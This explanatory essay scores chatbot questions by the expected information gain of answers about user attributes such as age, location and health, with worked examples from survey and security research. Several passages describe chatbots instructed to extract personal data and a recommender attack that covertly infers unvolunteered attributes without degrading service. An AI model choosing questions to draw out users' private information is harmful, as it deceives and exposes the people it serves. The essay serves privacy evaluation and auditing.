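# Scoring chatbot questions by how much the answers reveal about the user

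## Why score the questions a chatbot asks

Chatbots ask users questions, and a reply can reveal more than it states. An evaluator can rate a question before the user replies, by how much the likely answer would narrow an estimate of some fact about the user, such as their age band, home town, diagnosis or identity. A *user attribute* is any such fact that the evaluator wants to protect. The rating uses mathematics from information theory and has precedents in survey research and recommender systems (the software that suggests films or products). Its parts are established, but no published evaluation appears to apply exactly this rating to chatbot transcripts, so the method as a whole is not yet tested.

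A user asks a chatbot for a twelve-week plan for running 10 kilometres. The chatbot agrees to help, then asks which phone the user first owned. The question sounds like small talk, and the user answers, "A Nokia 3310."

Nokia released the 3310 in late 2000 and stopped making it in December 2005. *Youth Perspectives on the Recommended Age of Mobile Phone Adoption* (Richter, Adkins and Selkie, 2022) surveyed a US panel aged 14 to 24 in early 2018. The 465 members who gave an age for getting a first phone put it at 12.2 years on average, with a standard deviation of about two years. Someone who got a new 3310 at that age would be between 33 and 38 in late 2026.

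The answer is evidence of the user's age but falls well short of proof. The panel is younger than the 3310's first teenage owners, so its average applies to them only roughly. Seven of its members had inherited their phone, so the model doesn't reliably indicate the year they got it. Many adults also bought a 3310. Opinium's *Tech and Devices* (2025), a poll of 2,000 UK adults, found that 34% of device owners were over 40 when they first owned a smart device. That figure covers smart devices and not phones of every kind, but it shows that people who had already grown up when a technology arrived need not have been young when they first owned it.

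### Why a filter passes the question

The usual technical safeguard is a filter for personally identifiable information (PII), which finds items such as names and account numbers in a text and masks them. One recent example is Privacy Filter, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) dates its release to 22 April 2026. The filter labels eight kinds of information: private persons, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It has no label for phone models, so even when it works as intended, it would let both the chatbot's question and the user's answer through.

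OpenAI reports that its filter has an F1 score of 96% on a standard masking benchmark, a figure that combines the share of personal items the filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Even a filter with a perfect score would catch only the kinds of item on its list, and OpenAI says that the filter's behaviour reflects its label taxonomy. A longer list would not help much either. If a developer added "phone model" as a ninth label, the chatbot could still find evidence of the user's age by asking about their first games console, or what was on television after school. An answer is evidence of age because of how it relates to the population of people who might give it, and inspecting the words alone will not reveal that relation. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models can exploit such relations in ordinary text.

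Leaving the judgement to users also looks unpromising. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave 240 US participants four short texts each and asked which of eight attributes someone could infer from each text. They did only a little better than chance. The texts were synthetic online comments, not replies to a chatbot, so the result should be applied to chatbots with some caution, but a person chatting about running shoes and old phones is unlikely to notice more of what they reveal.

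### Direct and indirect questions

A *direct question* asks for the attribute itself, as in "How old are you?" *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports a trial of chatbots instructed to collect personal data, in which one asked "Where do you live?" and then "Which specific city or area?" An *indirect question* asks about something else, and its answer is evidence about the attribute. The phone question is indirect with respect to age.

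The same question can be direct for one attribute and indirect for another. For example, a request for a postcode is a direct question about location and an indirect one about income. An evaluator therefore has to name the attribute before classifying the question.

Directness is also a poor guide to how much an answer reveals. "Are you over 18?" asks about age directly, but the answer would reveal almost nothing about a member of a veterans' running club, since everyone there would say yes. The answer to "What year did you leave school?" reveals the user's age to within a year or two, even though the question doesn't mention age. Direct questions differ from indirect ones in giving the user a chance to object. A user who wants to keep their age private can decline to state it, but has no obvious reason to decline an indirect question, such as one about their phone.

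A user's answer can reveal personal information whether or not the chatbot's developer intended it to. A chatbot might ask about old phones because friendly people do, and the answer would reveal just as much about the user's age.

### Rating the question or counting the disclosure

Privacy evaluations more often look at what the user disclosed. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), which studies chatbot agents that keep a memory between sessions, uses a language model as a judge. Given the dialogue so far and the user's next message, the judge decides for each of 24 attributes whether that message states or explicitly confirms a value. "I turn 34 next week" counts as stating age. An assistant's question, or an assumption the user has not confirmed, does not count by itself. Under these rules, the judge would very likely record "A Nokia 3310" as no disclosure of age.

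*Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) also covers attributes that a conversation only implies, which it distinguishes from information that users state. For instance, a user who keeps bringing academic material to a chatbot is probably a researcher or a university teacher. Its method is to ask the chatbot to infer a profile of the user, item by item, starting with name and age. Such a profile could well include the Nokia, but only after the user has answered.

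Waiting for the user's answer makes the chatbot's score depend partly on the user. If two users both get the phone question, one might name the 3310 while the other writes "I'd rather just get the plan." Any count of disclosures, however broadly it defines them, would differ between the two conversations even though the chatbot behaved identically in both. Cautious test users would make an intrusive chatbot look discreet, and talkative ones would make a discreet chatbot look intrusive. If the evaluator rates the question instead, both conversations get the same score at that point.

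Survey researchers have done something similar. *How to ask sensitive multiple choice questions* (2018) assesses a survey design by how much information a respondent's answer would reveal and how much privacy the respondent would keep. A researcher can work out both before conducting any interviews.

Counting what users reveal still has some advantages. It uses existing text, whereas rating a question means estimating answers that nobody has given yet, and the estimate may be wrong. It also includes what users volunteer without being asked, which a rating of questions misses. The count is the relevant number for a user who wants to know what a company now holds about them, while the rating is more relevant for judging how the chatbot behaves.

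### Priors, posteriors and bits

To score how much an answer reveals, an evaluator needs a way to measure uncertainty. A fair coin that has been tossed but not yet seen has two equally likely results and *one bit* of uncertainty. Two such coins have four equally likely results and two bits of uncertainty. Each further bit doubles the number of possibilities, as the digital-rights group EFF explains in a primer for general readers. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to predict, so it has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and a coin with two heads has none.

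The general name for this quantity is *entropy*: the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, in bits. The calculation starts from surprise. A result with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, which makes one bit for a probability of a half, two for a quarter and three for an eighth. Entropy is the average surprise, with each result weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The calculation for the coin also works for the runner's age, split into three bands. Before the chatbot asks anything, the evaluator assumes that a user who wants a running plan has a 25% chance of being under 30, a 50% chance of being 30 to 49, and a 25% chance of being 50 or over. These starting probabilities are the *prior*, and their entropy is (0.25 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) = 1.5 bits.

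That figure can be pictured as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the band. The best first question is "Are you between 30 and 49?" Half the time the answer is yes, and no more questions are needed. Otherwise one more question settles it, so the average is one and a half questions.

Then the user says "A Nokia 3310." To update the probabilities, the evaluator needs to know how common that answer is in each age band. Suppose the chatbot asked 1,000 such users and got the following results. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible, since a few of the youngest users would have been handed down an old phone and some of the oldest would have bought their first one late.

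| Age band | Users | Users whose first phone was a Nokia 3310 | Prior | Probability after that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 250 | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| 30 to 49 | 500 | 80 | 50% | 80% |
| 50 and over | 250 | 15 | 25% | 15% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

One hundred people give this answer, and 80 of them are between 30 and 49. So the probability of that band rises from 50% to 80%, and the probabilities of the other two fall. The revised probabilities are the *posterior*. Their entropy is about 0.88 bits, so the answer removed 0.62 of the original 1.5 bits. A truthful reply to "How old are you?" would have removed all 1.5, since it leaves no doubt about the band.

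A question's form can limit how much its answer reveals. *How to ask sensitive multiple choice questions* notes that a single yes-or-no question reveals at most one bit. It comes close to that maximum when about half the population would say yes. The question about being 30 to 49 splits the runners exactly in half. "Are you over 90?" is also a yes-or-no question, but it would tell the evaluator next to nothing because almost every runner's answer is predictable.

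How much an answer reveals depends on the prior, meaning what was already known about the user. EFF calculates that learning a stranger's star sign yields 3.58 bits about who they are, because one person in twelve shares it, but it yields nothing to somebody who already knows the stranger's birthday. If the runner had begun by pasting in a race entry form with a date of birth on it, the answer to the phone question would reveal nothing further about age. Any score for a question is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator states what they assumed the chatbot already knew.

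The 0.62 bits are also for only one answer to the question. Nine hundred of the thousand users would have answered differently, perhaps with an iPhone or a model that half the country owned at some point. A rating of the question made in advance has to take those answers into account too.

### Who would use the score, and who could misuse it

An evaluator testing a model before release could give several chatbots the same hundred tasks and compare the scores of the questions they ask, without any real person having to disclose anything. An auditor with a pile of transcripts could sort the chatbot's questions by score to decide where to look first. The phone question would come out on top even though no filter had flagged it, and even in conversations where the user had refused to answer. Even before the evaluator's test, a developer could use the score to choose the less revealing of two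 questions that would improve the running plan equally.

All three want the score so they can keep it low. Someone who wants to extract data can run the same calculation and pick the question with the highest score. The idea is well over a decade old. In *Recommending with an Agenda*, Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) built attacks in which a recommender system chooses which items to ask users to rate, so that the ratings expose attributes that users have not volunteered, such as age or gender. The attacks needed significantly fewer ratings than methods that do not choose their questions, and the recommendations stayed as good as before.

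That last result should worry an auditor more than the efficiency does. If a chatbot can extract information about users without making its service worse, auditors can't rely on user satisfaction to reveal the extraction. The people who check chatbots have more to gain from a description of the score than people who would misuse it, because the 2013 work suggests that those people have had the essentials for a long time.

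### What the answer reveals and what the task needs

A question can score low and still be unacceptable. On the invented figures above, "How old are you?" would reveal 1.5 bits and the Nokia answer 0.62, so an evaluator who looked only at bits would prefer the phone question. Most people would prefer the age question. The user's first phone is irrelevant to a running plan, but age can matter, since an older beginner may need more rest days, and the user can see why the chatbot is asking.

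The comparison therefore needs to cover both what the answer reveals and how much the task needs it. Data-protection law has a related principle called data minimisation. Users seem to apply something like it unprompted. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, one participant who wanted help exploring new opportunities expected questions about skills and objected when the chatbot asked for a name and an age.

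A question can be very useful and also reveal a lot about the user. An honest answer to "Have you injured a knee in the past year?" reveals a good deal about the user's health, but a chatbot that didn't ask might give an injured runner a plan that makes the injury worse.

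## Expected information gain about a user attribute

The 0.62 bits for the Nokia answer are a score for one reply. The *expected information gain* (EIG) of a question is the average fall in entropy over all the replies the user might give, with each reply weighted by its probability. With A for the user attribute and R for the reply:

EIG = H(A) − H(A | R)

H(A) is the entropy of the prior. H(A | R), read as "the entropy of A given R", is the uncertainty that remains after the reply, on average. To find it, the evaluator works out the posterior for each possible reply r, takes the entropy of each posterior, and averages them:

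H(A | R) = Σ P(r) × H(A | R = r)

Information theorists call the difference between the two terms the *mutual information* of the attribute and the reply.

Expected information gain (EIG) comes from the design of scientific experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's information theory to compare experiments by how much information they were expected to provide. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe EIG as the most commonly used objective in Bayesian experimental design. When the measure is applied to a conversation, the question is treated as the experiment and the reply as the result. Experimenters want a high score, but a privacy evaluator using the same formula hopes for a low one.

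Lindley meant his measure for cases where the aim is to gain knowledge, not to reach a decision. It therefore gives a bit of information about age the same weight whether or not anyone could use it to harm the user.

### The first-phone question in full

Suppose a chatbot asks a broader group of users than the runners, "What was your first phone?" The evaluator sorts the replies by whether that phone was a smartphone, a keypad mobile or a landline. The prior over the three age bands is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which has an entropy of 1.57 bits. The probabilities below are invented. A real evaluator would have to estimate them from surveys or with a language model.

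| Age band | Prior | Smartphone | Keypad mobile | Landline only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 30 to 49 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 50 and over | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The chance that a user is under 30 and replies "a smartphone" is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. For the middle band it is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and for the oldest 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. These add up to 0.286, so about 29% of users would name a smartphone. Dividing each figure by 0.286 gives a posterior of 84% under 30, 14% in the middle band and 2% in the oldest. Its entropy is 0.73 bits, so this reply would reduce the original 1.57 bits by 0.84 bits.

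That 0.84 is a *realised gain*, the change in entropy after one particular reply. The same steps give the other two.

| Reply | Probability of reply | Under 30 | 30 to 49 | 50 and over | Entropy left (bits) | Realised gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | 0.286 | 84% | 14% | 2% | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Keypad mobile | 0.544 | 11% | 63% | 26% | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| Landline only | 0.170 | 0% | 12% | 88% | 0.52 | 1.05 |

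The EIG is the average of the last column, weighted by how likely each reply is:

(0.286 × 0.84) + (0.544 × 0.29) + (0.170 × 1.05) ≈ 0.58 bits

The most common reply, a keypad mobile, is also the least revealing. An auditor who read only one transcript would probably see that reply and underestimate how much the question reveals on average.

A truthful reply to "How old are you?" removes all 1.57 bits of uncertainty whichever band the user belongs to, so its realised gain always equals its EIG. The phone question's EIG is a little over a third as large, so a user who declines to state their age but then talks about old phones still reveals, on average, that share of the information they meant to withhold.

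### The same score from the reply's side

The evaluator can also start from the reply:

EIG = H(R) − H(R | A)

Here H(R) is how unpredictable the reply is before the user gives it, and H(R | A) is how unpredictable it is, on average, to someone who already knows the user's age band. The difference is how much knowing the age band reduces that unpredictability on average.

The two forms agree because the order in which someone learns two facts doesn't affect the total surprise. The probability of a particular reply together with a particular age band is P(r) × P(a given r), and it is also P(a) × P(r given a). Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and averaging over all the pairs gives

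H(R) + H(A | R) = H(A) + H(R | A)

Subtracting H(A | R) and H(R | A) from both sides leaves the second form of the EIG on the left and the first on the right.

In the phone example, the three replies have probabilities of 0.286, 0.544 and 0.170, so H(R) is 1.43 bits. The entropy of the reply is 0.72 bits within the youngest age band, 0.75 within the middle one and 1.12 within the oldest. Their average, weighted by the prior, is 0.85 bits, so the EIG is 1.43 − 0.85 = 0.58 bits, as before.

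*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that the two orderings are equal but have different interpretations. The first describes someone trying to infer the user's age. The second is closer to how surveys report results, since a survey can tabulate first phones by age group directly.

The second form also shows why a reply that is hard to predict can reveal little about the user. "What did you have for breakfast?" has many possible replies, so H(R) is high. But knowing the user's age barely helps to predict the reply, so H(R | A) is nearly as high and the EIG about age is small.

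Some applications can ignore H(R | A). *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) uses the EIG to choose clarifying questions for a language model to ask when a task is ambiguous. The unknown is the solution the user wants, such as a piece of code, and the paper assumes that each candidate solution determines one true answer to each question. H(R | A) is then zero, and the EIG equals the entropy of the answer. Age does not determine a person's first phone, so ignoring H(R | A) there would score the phone question at 1.43 bits instead of 0.58.

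Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that real people may answer wrongly or say "I don't know", but leave both out of their model for simplicity. An evaluator scoring the phone question can allow for wrong answers by filling the table with what people in each band would say, including those who misremember.

### Upper and lower limits

The EIG is never negative. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) explains that learning a result reduces entropy on average, and that the reduction is zero only when the result and the unknown quantity are independent. For example, a question has zero EIG for age only if people of every age would answer it in the same proportions.

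Each form of the EIG gives an upper limit. Entropy can't be negative, so the first form implies that the EIG can't exceed H(A), meaning that a question can't remove more uncertainty about age than there was. The second form implies that it can't exceed H(R) either. With the replies sorted into three kinds, the phone question could therefore reveal at most 1.43 bits about any attribute, including income or nationality.

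The limit on H(R) is also why a yes-or-no question reveals at most one bit. Allowing more possible replies raises this limit, but Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that the most informative question would list every possibility and ask the user to pick one, which is unnatural and inconvenient.

The score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the attribute and the answers into categories. Huan and colleagues note that the EIG stays the same if the categories are only relabelled, and falls if distinct values of the unknown are merged. Merging the two older bands, so that the attribute becomes "under 30 or not", lowers the phone question's score from 0.58 bits to 0.43. Recording the exact phone model would raise the score or leave it unchanged. Two evaluators can compare their scores only if they used the same categories.

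### What is divulged and what is retained

*How to ask sensitive multiple choice questions* treats the mutual information between a respondent's true preference and their reply as the information they divulge, and the conditional entropy, H(A | R), as the privacy they retain. The two add up to the original entropy. For the phone question, users on average divulge 0.58 bits about their age band and retain 0.99.

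Before the 2014 Swedish general election, the paper's motivating case, most large polls underestimated support for the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party. If some of the party's voters were reluctant to admit their choice, a question that left them some privacy might get more honest replies. The paper analyses two such questions. In the *list method*, the interviewer shows the respondent five of the ten options and asks only whether their choice is among them. In the *pair method*, the respondent names their real choice and another picked at random, without saying which is which.

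The prior is the election result, which has an entropy of 2.80 bits. The list method reveals 0.93 bits and leaves 1.87 private, while the pair method reveals 2.06 and leaves 0.74. These figures are calculated from the design of the questions, not from respondents' behavior, so they measure how much privacy each method offers but not whether it makes people more truthful.

The paper also warns that its measures are averages over the population, while a respondent may care more about their own case. Under the pair method, a Sweden Democrat voter might draw "other parties" as the random second choice. The Sweden Democrats had 12.9% of the vote and "other parties" had 1.0%, so an interviewer who saw that pair could be about 93% sure that the voter's real choice was the Sweden Democrats. The voter would keep only 0.11 bits of privacy. Under the list method, the same voter would keep at least 1.07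 bits.

The same caution applies to chatbot questions. The phone question's EIG is 0.58 bits, but the 17% of users who had only a landline would reveal 1.05 bits. The average alone hides this difference, so an evaluator can also report the largest realised gain.

### What the user has already said

Suppose the user mentions their grandchildren before the chatbot asks about phones. The evaluator now puts the chance that the user is under 30 at practically zero, the middle band at 10% and the oldest at 90%. This lowers the entropy of the prior from 1.57 bits to 0.47. If the chances of each reply within a band stay the same, the phone question's EIG falls from 0.58 bits to 0.07. The EIG of "How old are you?" also falls, to 0.47 bits, because the mention of grandchildren has already revealed most of what the answer would have revealed about the age band.

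A personal detail can also make a later question more revealing. If the user instead mentions a discount for students and pensioners, the evaluator might consider under 30 and 50 or over equally likely and rule out the middle band. Uncertainty about age then falls from 1.57 bits to one, but the phone question's EIG rises from 0.58 bits to 0.64, because first phones distinguish the youngest users from the oldest very well. The score depends on whether the question bears on the remaining uncertainty, and a chatbot that chose its questions to extract data would look for such cases.

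Rainforth and colleagues describe the gain from the next experiment, given the results so far, as an ordinary expected information gain with an updated prior. They say nothing else usually needs to change, because earlier results affect the next one only through the quantity under study. That assumption is riskier in conversation. A user who says they grew up in a valley with no mobile signal has revealed little about their age, but has made "landline only" a more likely reply in every age band. The evaluator would have to revise the reply probabilities as well as the prior.

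### Replies that leave the evaluator less certain

After the remark about grandchildren, two of the three replies have a negative realised gain:

| Reply after the user mentions grandchildren | Probability of reply | 30 to 49 | 50 and over | Realised gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | 0.028 | 36% | 64% | −0.47 |
| Keypad mobile | 0.517 | 16% | 84% | −0.18 |
| Landline only | 0.455 | 1% | 99% | 0.38 |

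The evaluator was 90% sure that the user was 50 or over. If the user names a smartphone, that confidence falls to 64% and the entropy doubles. *A Note About Negative Information* (Gureckis, 2021) quotes Lindley as saying that a "surprising" result can leave an experimenter less sure than before, even though "any experiment is informative, on the average". The EIG here is still positive, at 0.07 bits, because the landline reply removes more uncertainty than the other two replies add when each is weighted by its probability.

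Gureckis wrote the note after getting confused over whether information gain can be negative. He attributes much of the confusion to terminology. Statisticians and cognitive scientists often use "information gain" for the change after one result, while information theorists use it for the average.

A user can lose privacy even when the realised gain is negative. If this user is in their forties, the smartphone reply raises the probability of the correct band from 10% to 36%, so the chatbot's estimate improves even though its entropy rises. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and the prior was concentrated on the wrong answer.

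For a single reply, an evaluator may therefore prefer the *relative entropy*, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

Σ posterior × log₂ (posterior ÷ prior)

This measure is never negative, and for the smartphone reply it is 0.34 bits. Huan and colleagues show that its average over all replies is exactly the EIG. The choice between the two measures therefore doesn't affect a question's rating, but it can change the sign of a reply's rating.

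The average gain is guaranteed to be positive only when the evaluator weights the replies by the probabilities that their own prior implies. Gureckis distinguishes this "subjective" average from the "empirical" average of real results, which can be negative if the prior poorly matches the people concerned. If, in an extreme case, all the users who mention grandchildren were between 30 and 49, 85% of them would say "a keypad mobile" and 10% "a smartphone", and the average realised gain would be −0.18 bits, against a predicted gain of 0.07.

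If a gap like that persisted over many conversations, it would suggest that the evaluator's probabilities were wrong. Rainforth and colleagues likewise say that, for experiments, the method works only as well as the model matches reality. They consider this dependence arguably unavoidable when the data do not exist yet. If no accurate model is available, they say, simpler rules of thumb can work better.

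### A population prior or a conversation prior

The identically worded phone question scores 0.58, 0.07 and 0.64 bits under three different priors. Each score is correct for its prior, so the evaluator has to decide which prior fits the purpose.

A *population prior* is the distribution of ages among the chatbot's users before any of them has typed anything. It suits someone who wants to know how much an opening question would reveal about a typical user, such as a developer choosing between two sign-up questions or a tester comparing chatbots on their questions alone. The population still needs to be defined. The users of a running app and the adults of a country have different age profiles, so the same question will score differently for each.

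A *conversation prior* accounts for what the user has said so far. It suits an auditor measuring how much a chatbot stood to learn from a particular user at a particular moment. For the runner whose race entry form had already shown a date of birth, a population prior would overstate how much the phone question could reveal.

Scores computed with conversation priors don't reflect what the chatbot learned earlier in the conversation. If a chatbot asks "How old are you?" in its first message and gets a truthful reply, every later question will score zero for the age band, and the chatbot will seem discreet for the rest of the conversation. The auditor can correct for this by keeping a running total of the scores over the turns.

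Both priors are the evaluator's, and the chatbot's operator may have a better one. *How to ask sensitive multiple choice questions* has a similar problem. Its calculations assume that everyone knows how preferences are distributed in the population, but the paper acknowledges that nobody would need the survey if that were true, so it assumes only rough agreement. A chatbot evaluator may not be able to assume even rough agreement with the operator, who can have records that aren't in the transcript, such as a date of birth the user entered when opening an account.

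## Age, location, health and identity call for different measures

Merging two age bands lowered the phone question's score, so an evaluator has to decide how finely to divide attributes such as age and location. The health facts people most want to keep private are often rare, and rare facts contribute very little to the expected information gain (EIG) because it is an average.

### Age and location

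Suppose a user is equally likely to be any age from 18 to 81. There are 64 possible ages, so an evaluator measuring exact age starts with six bits of uncertainty. One who groups the ages into four 16-year bands starts with only two. "How old are you?" therefore scores six bits by exact age and two by band. If the reply to "What year did you leave school?" leaves two neighbouring ages possible, that question scores five bits by exact age and about two by band. Scoring by band makes the two questions look about equally revealing, although only the first gives the user's exact age.

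Location has more levels. Take a country with 1,024 towns of equal size, each with 256 equally populated streets. It has 32 local radio stations, each covering 32 towns, and in every town one street in eight has a bakery. The chatbot already knows the country. The EIG of three questions, in bits, is then:

| Question | By country | By town | By street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which town do you live in? | 0 | 10 | 10 |
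| Which local radio station do you listen to? | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Is there a bakery on your street? | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

If the user has already named their town, a "yes" to the bakery question cuts the possible streets from 256 to 32. An evaluator who measures location only by town would still rate the question harmless.

It is better to choose a grid based on what someone could do with the answer. An age check depends only on whether the user is over 18, a regional advertiser wants the town, and a stalker needs the street. The finest grid always gives the highest score, but it requires probabilities for every street or every year of age, which an evaluator seldom has, and it gives credit for detail that nobody would use.

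A second problem, which no choice of grid fixes, is that entropy ignores the distance between ages. Suppose one reply leaves the ages 34 and 35 equally likely, and another leaves 34 and 70. Both leave one bit of entropy, so both have a realised gain of five bits. But if the observer then guesses one of the two remaining ages, the guess is off by at most one year after the first reply and by as much as 36 years after the second. The EIG has the same problem because it depends only on probabilities, so relabelling the ages doesn't change it.

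An evaluator can also measure how far the best guess is, on average, from the user's true age. Before any reply, guessing 49 for every user gives an average error of 16 years. A reply that leaves only 34 and 35 as possible ages reduces the error to half a year. A reply that leaves only 34 and 70 raises it to 18 years, even though it also rules out 62 of the 64 ages.

The error in years also has a weakness. If a user's age must be either 34 or 70, the average error is large, but the user has very little privacy left, because one mention of grandchildren would practically settle which it is. The measure in bits reflects this, so it makes sense to report both. The same applies to location, with kilometres in place of years.

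### A rare condition

Suppose 1% of the people who ask for a running plan have a particular bowel disease, and the chatbot asks, "Do you have this disease?" The entropy of the prior is

(0.01 × 6.64) + (0.99 × 0.0145) ≈ 0.081 bits

A truthful reply removes all the uncertainty, so the expected information gain (EIG) is 0.081 bits. "Do you prefer to run in the morning or the evening?" scores a full bit if users are evenly split, about twelve times as much, but few people would consider it the more intrusive question.

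The realised gain is 0.081 bits whether the user says "yes" or "no", because the evaluator was already 99% sure that the user was healthy and either answer removes the little uncertainty that remained. But a "yes" tells the chatbot something that is true of one person in a hundred, so it carries 6.64 bits of surprise. *How to ask sensitive multiple choice questions* uses this figure, −log₂ p, to measure how much a respondent gives away by revealing their own position.

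An indirect question gives a stranger result. The chatbot asks, "Do you plan your routes around toilets?" Suppose 60% of people with the disease would say yes, and 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users the replies would be:

| | With the disease | Without it | Total | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 495 | 555 | 10.8% |
| No | 40 | 9,405 | 9,445 | 0.4% |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

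A "yes" makes the disease almost eleven times as likely. It also raises the entropy from 0.08 bits to 0.49, because 10.8% is much closer to an even chance than 1%. The realised gain is therefore about −0.41 bits. A "no" has a realised gain of 0.04 bits, and the EIG, the weighted average over both replies, is 0.016 bits. By that measure, the toilet question reveals about one-sixtieth as much as the question about mornings and evenings.

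### Would the observer guess better?

One alternative measure is how often someone who reads the reply would guess the attribute correctly. *Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) compares several ways of valuing a question and defines *probability gain* as the rise in the chance of a correct guess, averaged over the replies. Items in the 2013 recommender attack were also chosen by expected error.

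Before the toilet question, the best guess is that the user is healthy, which has a 99% chance of being right. "Healthy" remains the best guess after either reply, with an 89.2% chance of being right after a "yes" and 99.6% after a "no". Weighted by how likely each reply is, these average to 99%, so the probability gain is zero. In general, a question has no probability gain if no reply to it would change the best guess.

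The EIG and the probability gain can rank questions in opposite orders. Nelson gives an example from an imaginary planet where 70% of the creatures are gloms and 30% are fizos. About 57% of gloms wear a hula hoop and no fizos do. Asking about the hoop identifies the species 40% of the time and otherwise leaves the two species equally likely. This removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty on average, but the best guess is still right 70% of the time, the same as without asking. A question about drinking tea removes only 0.16 bits but raises the chance of a correct guess by ten percentage points.

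Intuition doesn't settle whether to use information gain or probability gain. Nelson asked students to rank four questions by how well they would help identify a creature. Of the 148 students whose rankings he analysed, 32% ranked the questions in the order given by information gain and 27% in the order given by probability gain. The students were judging usefulness, and might have ranked the questions differently if asked how intrusive they were.

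Computer security has a close relative of probability gain. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, finds that Shannon's measures do not give very satisfactory security guarantees when they are used to measure leaks. The alternative starts from a secret's *vulnerability*, which is the chance that an attacker guesses it correctly in one try. The *min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of the ratio between the vulnerability after the reply, on average, and the vulnerability before it:

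leakage = log₂ (V after ÷ V before)

Probability gain is the difference between the same two numbers, so it is zero exactly when the leakage is zero. Both are zero for the toilet question. For the direct question about the disease, the leakage is log₂ (1 ÷ 0.99), or 0.014 bits.

One-guess measures suit secrets like passwords, where a guess that is probably wrong is of little use. But people act on suspicions about health. An insurer might lose ten times as much by accepting a customer with the disease as by turning away a healthy one. It would then do best to refuse anyone whose chance of having the disease is above one in eleven, or 9.1%. A "yes" to the toilet question raises the user's chance from 1% to 10.8%, so the insurer would refuse them. One-guess measures score this question at zero, so they don't capture this harm. Security researchers have generalised min-entropy leakage to *g-leakage*,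 which handles such cases by letting the analyst set how much each guess is worth to the attacker.

### Ratios and worst answers

The "yes" stands out when the evaluator uses ratios. It raises the probability of disease to 10.8 times the prior, while a "yes" to the direct question raises it to 100 times the prior, from 1% to certainty. A related measure from survey research, *jeopardy*, divides the rate at which people with the sensitive trait give a particular answer by the rate among people without it. Here it is 60% ÷ 5% = 12, so the answer multiplies the odds of disease by 12, from 1:99 to 12:99.

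An evaluator can calculate jeopardy without knowing how common the disease is, which is a practical advantage. *How to ask sensitive multiple choice questions* notes that this holds only when there is a single sensitive alternative. If the evaluator wants to protect several diagnoses, the jeopardy of an answer depends on how common each one is.

Ratios also don't show how high the probability ends up. An answer that raises the probability of a very rare disease from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a ratio of 100, the same as the "yes" that reveals the bowel disease for certain. But the user still almost certainly doesn't have the rare disease. So anyone reporting the ratio has to report the posterior probability too.

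Averaging jeopardy over the possible answers works badly as a way to give a question a single score. Nelson raises this problem for *diagnosticity*, which is the same ratio, inverted when it falls below one. He recorded the features of about 500 passers-by on a university campus and asked which feature would best reveal a person's gender. No man wore a skirt and no woman had a beard, so asking about either feature has infinite diagnosticity. But asking about skirts would lead to a correct guess only 52% of the time, and asking about beards 59%, compared with 93% for hair length.

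A privacy evaluator has more reason than Nelson to care about rare, decisive answers, because real users give them. But almost any open question can draw one. When asked what they had for breakfast, one user in a hundred thousand might name a drug that doctors prescribe only for the bowel disease. If that user makes the average infinite, the average doesn't distinguish the breakfast question from a direct question about the disease.

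Security policies address the same concern in a more usable way. Hicks, in *Dynamically Enforcing Knowledge-based Security Policies*, describes software that estimates what an adversary knows about secret data and refuses a query if any response could push that knowledge over a threshold. The slides for *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* use age as an example, with a 15% limit on the probability the adversary assigns to the true age. According to the slides, a refusal can also reveal information. If the software refused only when the real answer was too revealing, the adversary could learn about the secret from the refusal, so the software has to check every possible value of the secret.

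Under a 15% limit on the probability of disease, the toilet question would pass and the direct question would fail. The limit has to apply only to the disease. If it also covered good health, every question would fail, because the prior for "healthy" is already 99%. A worst-answer rule also ignores how likely the worst answer is, so it helps to report that probability too.

### How close the observer comes to the truth

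None of these measures depends on whether the user really has the disease. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argue in *Belief in Information Flow* that they should, because an attacker can be certain and wrong. In their example, a password is A, B or C, and the attacker gives A a 98% chance and the others 1% each. The real password is C. The attacker tries A, fails, and now thinks B and C are equally likely. The attacker's uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so a measure based on uncertainty shows no leak, even though the probability they give to the real password has risen from 1% to 50%.

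Clarkson and his co-authors use relative entropy to measure how far the attacker's belief is from the truth. When the truth is a single value, this distance is −log₂ of the probability the attacker assigns to it. In the password example, the distance falls from 6.64 bits to 1 bit, so the attacker's belief becomes 5.64 bits more accurate.

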